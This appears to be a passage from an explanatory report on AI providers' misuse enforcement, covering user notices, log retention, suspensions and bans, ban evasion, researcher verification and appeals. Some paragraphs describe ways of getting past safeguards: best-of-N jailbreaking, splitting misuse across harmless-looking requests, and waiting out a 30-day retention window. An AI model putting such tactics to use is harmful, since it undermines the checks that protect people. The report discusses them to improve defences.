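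But moderators didn't choose at random which users got an explanation. They may have explained more often to people who seemed willing to learn, and communities that explain their removals may differ in other ways. The researchers used statistical models to adjust for some of these differences, but others could still have affected the results.

The result is also hard to apply to AI. Many Reddit removals enforce house rules, such as how to title a post, and a poster who learns the rule can follow it and still make their point. An attacker who sets off fewer flags after an explanation may have given up, or may have learned to avoid the classifier. The Reddit evidence therefore supports explanations mainly where there is a permitted way to do the task, as there is for Marta, who can test her server under a documented authorisation. No version of a request for sexual images of children is acceptable,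 so the notice has to serve a different purpose in that case.

### Warnings meant to deter or help

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced warnings of this kind for ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the warnings interrupt attempts to find child sexual abuse material, explain the consequences and direct the person to help. OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Further violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

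The pause gives someone acting on impulse time to stop and seek the help offered. Deterrence alone might push a frightened person towards a service with fewer checks. But removing the conversation makes a mistaken flag harder to contest. A survivor describing their own abuse, or a parent asking what to do about a message sent to their child, could lose the conversation and the advice in it. OpenAI seems aware of the general problem, since it worked with Anthropic and Google to commission guidance on how AI systems should respond when people disclose abuse.

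One of OpenAI's advisers, Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. The best-known such trial ran on Pornhub in the United Kingdom. People who searched for terms associated with child abuse saw a warning and a chatbot, which directed them to Stop It Now, a confidential helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. Searches for these terms fell during the trial, and some people then sought help.

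The fall is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the messages changed what people wanted or did elsewhere. The site showed the messages to everyone in the country who used the listed terms, so there was no comparison group from the same period. Some users may have moved to another site or learned which words to avoid. The warning and the chatbot also appeared together, so their effects are hard to separate. The helpline contacts are better evidence for the chatbot because people made them through its link, though a few might have found the helpline anyway.

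OpenAI's design has a similar problem. It introduced a warning, an offer of help, the removal of the conversation and a suspension together, so if repeat requests fall, nobody will know which part was responsible. Requests are also bound to fall during the first 24 hours because the person can't use ChatGPT, so a fair comparison would start when access returns. OpenAI could block and suspend everyone in the same way but choose between two wordings at random, then compare how many people in each group try again and how many contact a helpline. This experiment wouldn't require giving anyone the forbidden material.

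### Two sample notices

The notice below is for Marta's server job, where a mistake is likely. The operator's software would have to supply the details.

| Line in the notice | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "We stopped this task because an automated check flagged a web page your assistant opened." | It reveals that a check fired and names the source, so Marta knows to look at the bulletin and not at her own instructions. It doesn't quote the passage. |
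| "The category is cybersecurity. These checks are often wrong, and this flag alone doesn't mean you broke a rule." | The category tells her what evidence might help. The rest is simply accurate, given how few first flags are right. |
| "Your assistant changed 19 of 40 servers. Please check them before you continue." | A half-finished change may be more urgent for the hospital than the flag. The line should appear only if the operator has confirmed the count. |
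| "You can continue without that page or ask us to review the flag." | Both options let her get on with legitimate work without guessing at new wording and collecting more flags. |
| "If you continue with a different model, we'll show its name beside each answer." | She can decide how much to rely on the result. |
| "Reference: 4471." | A reviewer can find the case without asking her to send the material again. |

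A notice about a serious violation should have a firmer tone and offer the user fewer choices. This notice is for a user who asked for sexual content about a child, where a reviewer has confirmed the flag.

| Line in the notice | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "We blocked your request because it sexualised a child. A trained reviewer confirmed this." | The user learns the rule and knows that a person was involved. The company must leave out the second sentence if nobody has looked. The notice doesn't repeat the request, which would reproduce the material and show which words to change. |
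| "Our rules never allow this, and it may be a crime where you live." | A vague reference to "unsafe content" would hide how serious the matter is. "May" is necessary because laws differ. |
| "You can't use your account until 14:00 tomorrow." | An exact time prevents confusion and needless messages to support. |
| "If you do this again, we may close your account or report you to the authorities." | The user can see what another attempt would risk. The line makes no promise that the company hasn't already made a report, since it may have had to. |
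| "If you're worried about your thoughts or behaviour, this helpline can talk to you now." | Someone may be more willing to seek help at this moment than later. The link should go to a service in the user's country and keep working during the suspension. |
| "If someone has hurt you, or you're worried about a child, you can get help here." | Even a reviewer can misread a disclosure, and a person in danger shouldn't have to win an appeal first. |
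| "To challenge this decision, use reference 8820." | The user may no longer be able to see the conversation, so the reference has to identify it for them. |

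## What should be logged, who may read it and for how long?

The reference numbers in the sample notices are useful only if the company keeps the records they refer to. A reviewer needs the flagged passage and enough of the conversation to understand it. Someone deciding an appeal needs the same text weeks later, along with the original decision. To spot a pattern across sessions, the company needs a label that connects them. It also needs consistent records of many cases, but no names, to measure how often its checks are wrong. One reason to keep less is that police with a warrant can ask for whatever the company still has.

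### A sample record

This invented record covers the afternoon when the software maker's bulletin stopped Marta's agent.

| Field | Example | Can it outlast the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and user label | 4471; a hashed safety identifier | Yes, though it still points to Marta |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:07 UTC | Yes |
| Model and check version | Main model 5.0; cybersecurity check 12 | Yes |
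| Category | Cybersecurity | Yes |
| Score | 0.91 (the check fires at 0.80) | Yes |
| Source of the passage | Web page the agent opened | Yes, without the page's address |
| Action taken | Stopped the task after 19 of 40 servers | Yes |
| Notice shown | Agent notice, version 3 | Yes |
| Reviewer decision | False positive | Yes, if the notes don't quote the conversation |
| Flagged text | The passage and the steps around it | No |
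| Deletion dates | Text: 3 December 2026. Rest: 3 November 2027 | Yes |

Most of this record is still useful after the conversation is deleted. If the company considers raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, it can count how many past flags would disappear and use the reviewers' decisions to check how many of those were correct. If it discovers that version 12 wrongly flags security bulletins, it can find every account that version flagged and lift any penalties. Operators can keep a similar record without storing prompts, since Anthropic reports which classifier declined a request.

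Even without the text, the record is about a person, because the hashed label connects it to Marta's account. A leaked category such as child abuse could ruin someone even if the flag was wrong. European law treats the record as personal data for as long as someone can reasonably link it to her.

The text has an earlier deletion date because it is the most sensitive part of the log. An appeal should pause deletion. Otherwise, if someone appeals on day 29, the evidence may be deleted before anyone looks at it.

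### Who may read the conversation

People confide in chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, often because they expect that no person will read what they write. Human review breaks that expectation, mostly for people who did nothing wrong. In the earlier example, running a second automated check before staff read anything would reduce the number of wrongly flagged conversations they read from 9,999 to 200.

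Microsoft uses that order for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud. AI models review flagged text first, without storing it, and people review it when necessary, for example when the automated result is too uncertain. The human reviewers work on secured workstations, look up individual records by request number and need a manager's approval for access. Those who review text from models deployed in the European Economic Area are based there.

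Anthropic lets only designated members of its Trust & Safety team read consumer chats to enforce its rules, and only when they need to know. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes stricter controls for business customers of its most capable models, including a log of every access that reviewers can't alter. Such a log discourages snooping as long as someone outside the review team reads it. Eligible organisations can also get their own audit logs. Individual users should at least learn that a person has read their conversation, once telling them can't harm an investigation.

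Reviewers could also work without seeing users' names. When users let Anthropic train on their chats, it removes the link to their user ID before any review, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. A misuse reviewer needs the account's history, but a pseudonym can link the chats in that history as well as an email address can.

A law firm or a bank may break its own obligations as soon as an outsider reads the logged text, however discreet that person is. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers wanted their own staff to do the reviewing, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

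Large customers can often get an exemption from human review. Under its usual rules, Google's cloud service by default exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review for abuse monitoring, but not those on the standard online terms. Microsoft lets approved customers turn human review off, but warns that this may make its abuse detection less accurate. Privacy therefore depends partly on bargaining power, even though someone who tells a consumer app about a miscarriage has at least as good a claim to privacy as a bank does.

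### How long companies keep it

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, for consumers, and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, for businesses, give separate retention periods for flagged text and for its classifier scores. OpenAI publishes one general retention period for its API logs, which can hold prompts, responses and classifier results. Google has several retention periods, including one for the Gemini API in *Additional usage policies*.

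| Service | Text without a flag | Flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer apps | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days | No separate period; longer if the law or safety requires it |
| Microsoft, Azure | Automated review stores none | Stored for human review; no period given |
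| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Not logged for this purpose | Prompts only, up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and recent GPT models | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |

A longer retention period can be less intrusive if it covers fewer conversations. Suppose each of Google's two main rules applied to the million conversations in the earlier example. Keeping all of them for 55 days would take 55 million conversation-days of storage. Keeping only the 10,098 flagged ones for 90 days would take about 0.9 million, or roughly a sixtieth as much.

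Anthropic's two-year retention period is harder to defend because it applies when an automated system flags a chat, even if no person confirms the violation. If a reviewer finds that the flag was a false positive, the company should delete the text once the time for an appeal has passed, unless the user agrees to let it keep the text to improve the classifier. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train safety models on flagged chats even though it didn't otherwise train on users' conversations. A mistaken flag could therefore also allow the company to train on a chat it would otherwise have excluded.

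A company can keep classifier scores for five years after it deletes the text they came from. Without the text, nobody can check whether a score was right, and a 0.91 from a long-retired classifier means little. Old scores may still be useful for statistics, but they shouldn't justify a ban unless the record also contains a reviewer's decision.

Customers may also struggle to tell which rule applies to them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company doesn't retain API conversations by default, except with its most capable models. Its page for businesses says it deletes them within 30 days. The two are compatible if 30 days is only an upper limit, but a hospital's lawyer would have to confirm that with Anthropic.

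### When the provider stores nothing

Zero data retention removes the text that reviewers and appeals depend on. It also makes some misuse almost impossible to detect, because the evidence is spread across many requests.

Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A check that examines each request separately treats the 300th like the first. A count of blocked requests would show the volume, but not whether the user was varying one forbidden prompt or, like Marta, trying to explain a job.

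Even a count fails when no single request looks suspicious. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is ordinary for an engineer. The provider can connect them only if it keeps the text, or at least a summary of it.

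For this reason, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, since 9 June 2026. The rule mainly affected businesses that previously had zero data retention, as consumer apps already stored conversations. Anthropic also wanted to detect thieves using a customer's stolen credentials, which is difficult without earlier traffic for comparison. These reasons justify keeping text for some time, but they don't show why the period should be 30 days rather than 10 or 90. An attacker who knows the limit can also wait more than 30 days between steps.

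Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that it led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models. In September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. Thirty-day retention remains the default, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers get temporary zero data retention on Fable for internal business applications while the new system rolls out. Anthropic can withdraw this exemption, including in response to misuse.

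To compensate for missing logs, OpenAI relies partly on the single-request blocks described earlier, which return the error code "cyber_policy". The classifier has to allow or block a borderline request immediately, so customers without logs probably face more interruptions in exchange for privacy. OpenAI can also restrict their access once suspicious traffic passes a threshold, which suggests that it keeps some count of their flags after the text is gone.

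Blocking requests one at a time can miss misuse split across two innocent-looking questions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across text that stays in storage the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict access. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant text.

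Under these designs, the provider no longer holds the text, but someone still has to store it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the research firm Greyhound says a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Gogia thinks the approach is feasible and expects verification to be the difficult part. If OpenAI sees "cybersecurity, high severity" and the customer replies that it was an authorised test, OpenAI can't check that claim without the text.

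Anthropic's version relies even more on the customer. Its alerts go to the customer's own staff, who now have to run the review queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank whose password has been stolen will want to read those alerts and has the staff to do it. A small firm may not have the staff, and a customer that is itself the attacker will ignore the alerts. The arrangement suits well-vetted organisations, but it would be a poor default for accounts that anyone can open with a credit card.

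Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under such an agreement, including conversations flagged by mistake, which the customer would most want deleted. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. With advance written notice, it can also make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Its staff may then read that customer's flagged text. Willing advises buyers to ask about metadata, logs and safety signals, since a promise about prompts may not cover them.

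### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. It doesn't set a limit in days, so keeping data for 30, 55 or 90 days could be lawful if the company can justify it. The regulation protects personal data and permits storage that has a proper basis, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data under Anthropic's rule violated the GDPR is too broad. A hospital would still have to justify letting another company hold its patients' details.

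People can also ask a company to delete their data. A banned user might do this to erase the record of the ban and open a new account. The company can generally refuse if its need to prevent misuse outweighs the user's interests. That is much easier to argue for a confirmed violation than for a score nobody reviewed.

US law sometimes forbids deletion. When a provider reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse, it must preserve the contents of the report for a year. Congress extended the period in 2024 from 90 days. The provider must also limit which employees can access the preserved material. If Anthropic kept reporting at its rate from the first half of 2026, it would be holding the contents of about 30,000 reports at any time.

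The two systems can conflict if a user in Germany requests deletion the day after such a report. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so the American duty isn't enough by itself. The company would need another ground for keeping the data, such as a legal claim. It should also be able to preserve the reported image and its context while deleting the user's unrelated conversations, which requires storing them separately.

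Governments can also ask companies to preserve data. OpenAI (2026) preserves a user's data for up to 90 days when US authorities request it, and for another 90 if they ask again. Except in emergencies, it requires a warrant or equivalent before giving them the content of conversations, but a subpoena can be enough for other information. A company should treat the category and score in a misuse record as content when it handles such requests, because an entry such as "explosives, 0.97" reveals much of what the person wrote.

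## When should a flag lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban?

An enforcement action needs better evidence than a refusal because it can cut the user off from everything they use the account for, including work that nobody has questioned, while a refusal withholds only one answer. Under Anthropic's usage policy, a blocked request doesn't by itself indicate a violation. Companies also have several options short of a ban.

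### The steps at each company

Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes the clearest sequence of responses, for customers of the Gemini API. Google may begin by emailing the customer to understand what they are doing and help them comply. It can then limit their usage, suspend them or, as a last resort and for serious violations, permanently end their access.

OpenAI can take similar steps against its users, choosing among them based on the law, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations. Anthropic warns API customers when the running total of violations across their whole account reaches certain thresholds. Its API policy, as reproduced by the tracking site ConductAtlas, also lets it throttle access, which reduces the number of requests a customer can send.

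| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Warning, sometimes with a deadline | Warning | Email about the customer's use |
| Partial limit | Limits on access or on sharing content | Throttling | Temporary usage limits |
| Temporary loss of access | Safety suspension | Suspension, or a hold on an organisation | Temporary suspension |
| Permanent loss of access | Closure, possibly of the user's other accounts too | Termination | Closure, possibly of other Google services too |

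Google's opening email is a good idea because it can improve the evidence with very little downside. Marta could have answered such an email with the hospital's letter before she lost access to anything. OpenAI may close an account if the user doesn't fix the problem by the deadline in a warning. That is fair only if the warning identifies the problem, and the developer accused of "Cyber Abuse" never learned what the problem was.

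The last row matters because losing other Google services could be far more disruptive than losing access to an AI model, which a user can usually replace with another.

A thief who has taken over an account can also trigger a flag, and punishing the owner would then add to the damage. OpenAI treats suspected break-ins as a security matter, separate from its safety suspensions, and tells the owner to change the password and replace any exposed keys.

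### Cases that skip the lower steps

Some violations are serious enough that a company bans the user after the first one. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company bans and reports any user who attempts to generate or upload child sexual abuse material. The 24-hour pause OpenAI introduced in November 2026 suggests that it now handles at least some attempts to find such material more gradually. OpenAI also has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist violence, and aims to revoke access immediately after determining that a user has committed a bannable offence.

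OpenAI's reviewers assess flagged accounts, whereas Google says only that its employees may assess flagged content. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, so people are unlikely to have reviewed every case. Many of the bans, such as those on sign-ups from unsupported countries, probably didn't need human review.

A person should decide whenever the right response depends on what the user meant, even in the most serious categories of misuse. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports being banned after building a bot to moderate chats. The developer suspects that the bot's instructions about what to delete set off the check. This hasn't been confirmed, but a reviewer could have tested it quickly by reading the instructions. If waiting for a reviewer would be dangerous, the company can suspend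 the account first and let the reviewer decide whether to close it.

### A rule for choosing

Let p be the probability that the user is misusing the system, and H the harm at stake. Let e be the share of that harm the action would prevent, and C the cost of acting against an innocent user. Acting prevents an expected harm of p × eH, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when

p > C / (C + eH).

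With C = 1 and eH = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the company should act if it is more than 10% sure. With eH = 1, it needs to be more than 50% sure.

Easy re-registration can turn the first case into the second. Suppose H is 10. If a ban prevents 90% of the harm, eH is 9, but if most banned users open another account and the ban prevents only 10%, eH falls to 1. An innocent user who obeys the ban still suffers its full effect, while an attacker loses a few minutes. A company that keeps seeing banned attackers return should therefore demand more evidence before banning anyone until it makes returning harder.

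The formula compares an action with doing nothing, which is often the wrong comparison because the company could take a milder action instead. Suppose it could suspend the account for a few hours while a person reads the case, and that this would do a harm of 0.1 to an innocent user and prevent 80% of the harm from misuse. The company can then use the same formula to choose between suspending and banning, counting only the extra harm a ban would do to an innocent user and the extra harm from misuse it would prevent.

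| Choice | Extra cost if innocent | Extra harm prevented if guilty | Choose it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend instead of doing nothing | 0.1 | 8 | 1.2% |
| Ban instead of doing nothing | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Ban instead of suspending | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |

In the earlier example, a first flag was right about 1% of the time, which isn't quite enough to justify even a short suspension. After the second automated review, 32% of the remaining flags were right. At that rate, a ban would be better than doing nothing, but not better than a suspension. The company should suspend those accounts and ban only the users whose cases look considerably worse after a person has read them. These numbers are invented, but comparing a penalty with the next mildest one is useful whatever the numbers are.

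SMEX (2026), a digital-rights group, reaches a similar conclusion from human-rights law. It argues that a platform should first use less intrusive measures, such as suspending certain features, and permanently disable an account only as a last resort. The formula gives the same result as long as the milder measure prevents nearly as much harm.

It is much less helpful when nobody knows H. Suppose the harm is probably 10 but has a 1% chance of being 10,000, as someone might guess for a question about a dangerous virus. The average is then about 110, and with e at 0.9 the threshold for a ban falls from 10% to 1%. An operator could then ban a biologist on much weaker evidence because of a guess that nobody can check. For harms like these, it is better to rely on withholding the answer, which hurts an innocent person far less than a ban does.

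The formula also doesn't account for who is harmed by mistakes. Security staff, virologists and people who moderate abuse will trigger the checks repeatedly because of their jobs, so they may be wrongly flagged often even if the average error rate is low. If the company measures C by lost revenue, the formula will protect a bank better than a student. A user's right to hear the reasons for a ban shouldn't depend on this calculation.

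### Strikes and training

None of the three AI companies' policies specifies how many violations move an account to the next step, but Facebook and YouTube publish their numbers. The table combines Meta's *Restricting accounts* with YouTube's current rules.

| Stage | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | Strike 1: warning | Warning, no strike |
| Early penalties | Strikes 2 to 6: temporary limits on features such as posting in groups | Strike 1: one week without posting |
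| Later penalties | Strikes 7, 8 and 9: 1, 3 and 7 days without posting | Strike 2: two weeks without posting |
| Final stage | Strike 10 onwards: 30 days without posting, then disabling if violations continue | Strike 3 within 90 days: possible permanent removal |

Both companies skip these steps for severe abuse. Otherwise, YouTube can remove a channel after four violations, while a Facebook account can stay up after ten. When Meta relaxed its system in 2023, it said that most people respond well to a warning, Silicon Republic reported. Meta's analysis suggested that waiting until the seventh strike to impose severe penalties still removed the determined offenders.

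Repeated penalties are useless if they don't affect the behaviour. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a permanent ban for the first time. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. But on Instagram these restrictions only stopped the user from broadcasting live, and the offending posts weren't live broadcasts.

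The Board upheld the ban. It also criticised the gap between losing live video and losing the account, and suggested a read-only period in which the user couldn't post. By the same reasoning, an AI company worried about Marta's exploit requests should first restrict her cybersecurity requests and keep helping with her spreadsheets.

The Board wants platforms to publish the thresholds for each penalty. An attacker could use them to stop one violation short of a ban, but ordinary users need to know roughly how close they are to losing their accounts. Telling each user their status would meet most of that need, and platforms could still keep the exact limits for the most serious categories private.

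Both platforms also offer training to people who have broken a rule for the first time. YouTube lifts the warning if the creator completes the training and doesn't break the same policy for 90 days. Meta removes the first strike as soon as the user finishes a short exercise, unless the violation was severe. According to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025), about 7.8 million Facebook and Instagram users opened an eligible notice in three months, and about 2.4 million of them completed the exercise.

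These figures show that many people will take the training, but they don't show whether it works. YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reports that more than 80% of creators who receive a warning never violate its policies again. That figure dates from the launch of the training, so it covers warnings without the training. It also has no comparison group, and some of those creators would have stopped anyway, and others may have left YouTube.

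In Meta's survey of people who started its training exercise, nearly half of the Facebook respondents said they hadn't known the rule, which is a good reason to teach it. But more than 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. The notice lets users either appeal or do the exercise. Someone who did nothing wrong may choose the exercise because it's quicker, and Meta then loses a chance to discover its mistake. An AI company that copies this system should let people who take the training also report that the flag was wrong.

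### Whether penalties reduce repeat offending

The best evidence on suspensions comes from two randomised experiments on the gaming platform Roblox. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) compared shorter and longer suspensions for 511,304 users in the first experiment and 262,745 in the second. First-time violators got either an hour or a day, and second-time violators got either one day or three (Northeastern University, *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*). All the users were at least 13 and had broken rules on harassment, bullying or scams.

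Longer suspensions reduced repeat offending, the number of later penalties and the number of reports from other users. In the first experiment, the reoffence rate fell by 13% among people with one violation but by only 4% among frequent violators. The effect faded but lasted at least three weeks, much longer than the suspensions. Time spent playing fell by at most 2%.

This is a real but modest benefit with little downside, since a 13% fall leaves most repeat offending in place. Everyone in the experiments received a suspension, so the results can't show whether a suspension works better than a warning.

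An earlier study of Wikipedia seems to contradict the Roblox result. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 established editors after their first temporary block for offences such as personal attacks. Within six months, 38.5% had been blocked again and 30% had stopped taking part in discussions. Longer blocks drove more people away but had no apparent effect on reoffending.

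Whether editors thought the block was fair mattered more. They reoffended more often if they considered it unfair and less often if they apologised. When a moderator shortened a block after a discussion, reoffending fell sharply.

But moderators chose the length of each block. If they gave longer blocks to people who seemed likely to offend again, that could have hidden a benefit of longer blocks. They may also have shortened blocks mainly for people who had already calmed down. The Roblox experiments are better evidence about duration because chance decided who got the longer suspension. The Wikipedia findings on fairness are plausible but don't prove that leniency reforms anyone, though a company has other good reasons to listen to the people it suspends.

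Milder measures don't always change behaviour either. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users, in which making offensive material less visible didn't change what people did. *I'll be back* (2021), an observational study of suspended Twitter accounts that later regained access, found that the tone of their tweets was similar before and after the suspension. Tone is a crude measure, since an angry tweet may break no rule.

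Bans can also displace misuse instead of stopping it. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that many people leave or become less toxic after a platform removes them, but that bans and restrictions can also push the behaviour to other places. The Instagram user who threatened the journalist kept posting on other companies' platforms, to a much smaller audience.

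That smaller audience is a reason to be careful about applying these results to AI. A harasser who moves to an obscure site loses most of the audience that made the harassment effective, so the ban helps even if the person hasn't changed. Someone using an AI model to write malware has no audience to lose. They can get the same model back with a new account, and a rival's model may be nearly as good. So e is probably lower for an AI ban than for a social media ban when re-registering is equally easy.

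Repeat offending is also harder to detect in a private conversation. On Roblox, other players can report a bully who starts again, but usually only the company can notice a chatbot user's second attempt. A fall in flags therefore doesn't prove that the user has reformed. And an attacker may need only one useful answer, in which case a suspension afterwards prevents little harm.

The platform results probably apply best to impulsive or careless misuse, such as asking for a humiliating fake picture of a colleague. A day's suspension may well make someone who does that think again. It is unlikely to discourage a criminal group that keeps spare accounts, and the weak effect on Roblox's frequent violators also suggests this.

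### Finding a banned user's other accounts

A ban prevents more harm if the company can recognise a banned user who returns. OpenAI may ban the user's other accounts too, and it tries to detect new ones. Anthropic rejects a phone number already used to verify another account. An attacker can buy another number, but buying numbers for a hundred accounts takes money and effort.

Behaviour can also reveal that a banned user has returned. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) studied 8,551 pairs of accounts on Wikipedia, each consisting of a banned account and the one its owner used next. The two accounts tended to have similar usernames, edit the same pages and write in similar ways. When the researchers' model searched for the banned account behind a new one, that account was nearly always at the top of its list. Predicting who would evade a ban was harder. The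 model gave an evader a higher score than a non-evader 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

AI companies would probably get worse results than these. The dataset contains only evaders whom Wikipedia identified, so it leaves out the people who disguised themselves best. Wikipedia edits are also public and permanent, but to compare writing styles, an AI company would have to keep banned users' conversations, which it may have promised to delete.

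Linking accounts also adds uncertainty. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that someone misused one account and 60% sure that a second account belongs to the same person. If the second account shows no signs of misuse itself, the chance that it belongs to a misuser is only 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. A family may share a payment card, and hundreds of hospital staff may share Marta's network connection. In the Instagram case, two of the linked accounts had also posted about the journalist, which is much stronger evidence than a shared address.

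If a restricted creator uses another channel to get around the restriction, YouTube may also remove channels in which that person repeatedly or prominently appears. This closes a loophole, but it could punish a co-host who has done nothing wrong. An AI company should review a linked account separately before closing it, and a brief suspension is usually enough during the review.

### Verifying researchers instead of punishing them

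Security and biology researchers need answers that would be dangerous if given to people who intend harm, and better penalties don't get them those answers. Trusted-access programmes try to identify these researchers in advance and relax some of the checks for them. Anthropic has one for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red, and Red gives approved organisations access to more specialised models.

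Such a programme can greatly change the odds that a request is misuse. Suppose 10% of all the people who ask for working exploit code are attackers, but only 0.5% of the verified people who ask are. A request from a verified user is then 20 times less likely to be misuse than the average request. Verification also makes a ban more effective, because a banned user can get a second email address much more easily than a second passport.

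For individual access to Daybreak, OpenAI requires a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, and applicants may have to prove their identity. The key makes sense because a thief could do more with a verified account than with an ordinary one. But the requirements may shut out students and independent researchers, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Even after approval, Blue users still face the standard safeguards on OpenAI's Astra model and have to choose another model if they want fewer refusals.

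An identity check is also a poor way to judge intent. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID and may ask for a selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*, but it doesn't accept employee badges. The check can establish who Marta is, but not whether her hospital authorised the test, and an employee with a valid passport can still attack their employer. Identity checks work better for simple questions, such as a user's age. Anthropic disables accounts that seem to belong to children, and *Age assurance on Claude* says the company will reinstate anyone who proves they are an adult.

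Some researchers will also object to handing over a passport. A company called Persona collects and holds the documents for Anthropic, which says it uses them only to confirm identity. When the checks began, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported concern about other uses despite that assurance. A researcher who uses a pseudonym because criminals have threatened them has an especially good reason to refuse, and Anthropic shouldn't treat a refusal as evidence of bad intent.

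The most serious objection to these programmes is that their decisions can be arbitrary. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In 2026, OpenAI admitted that a technical error in its verification process had led it to remove some people's Blue access. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. If those people had met the requirements before the error, OpenAI should have restored their access while it checked them again, because a researcher halfway through fixing a dangerous flaw may not be able to wait.

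## How should mistaken decisions be appealed and put right?

When OpenAI wrongly removed some researchers' Blue access, it told them to apply again, so the people harmed by the mistake had to correct it. An appeal should instead make the company re-examine its own decision. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer appeals, but users often don't know enough about the accusation to answer it.

### Appealing to OpenAI or Anthropic

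The procedures below come from OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts, OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*, and Anthropic's page on warnings and appeals.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appealing a ban | Link in the notification email, or an online form | Form on claude.ai, after logging in to the banned account |
| Appealing a warning | The same link or form | Email |
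| Reviewer | A person, for closed accounts | The Safeguards team |
| Time for a reply | "As promptly as possible" | "As soon as we can" |
| Getting data out after a ban | Request through a privacy portal | Self-service export, sometimes restricted |

Anthropic requires users to log in before they appeal, which shows that they control the account. A banned user who logs in finds the appeal form on the same screen as the options to export data or delete the account. If Marta's account were in good standing but Anthropic had paused her hospital's organisation, she would see the hold listed there and could request a review.

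Anthropic may limit what a banned user can export, depending on the violation. That is sensible, because someone banned for writing malware shouldn't be able to download it. But a novelist should get their drafts back, even if the ban was correct.

OpenAI asks users who appeal for their account details and any relevant context. If they suspect a break-in, it also asks for the dates and any unfamiliar charges. But OpenAI says only that it "may" tell users the reasons for a decision, and it's hard for users to supply relevant context without knowing those reasons.

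In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, one of several complaints on OpenAI's forum, horiyuko157 reports receiving the warning after using Codex only for ordinary web-page work, including building an HTML editor. The user asked what had caused the warning, which rule it concerned and whether a review could remove it. Support replied that an automated check might have mistaken the editor for misuse, but that only a manual review could confirm the cause, and the details might not be available even then.

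The user in *Account Deactivated* had already lost an appeal and asked how to disprove an accusation they didn't understand. Support replied that the outcome was unchanged and it couldn't provide more information. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a user suspected that some administrative commands had caused the ban. They said the notice had no appeal link, although OpenAI's help page tells people to use the link in that email.

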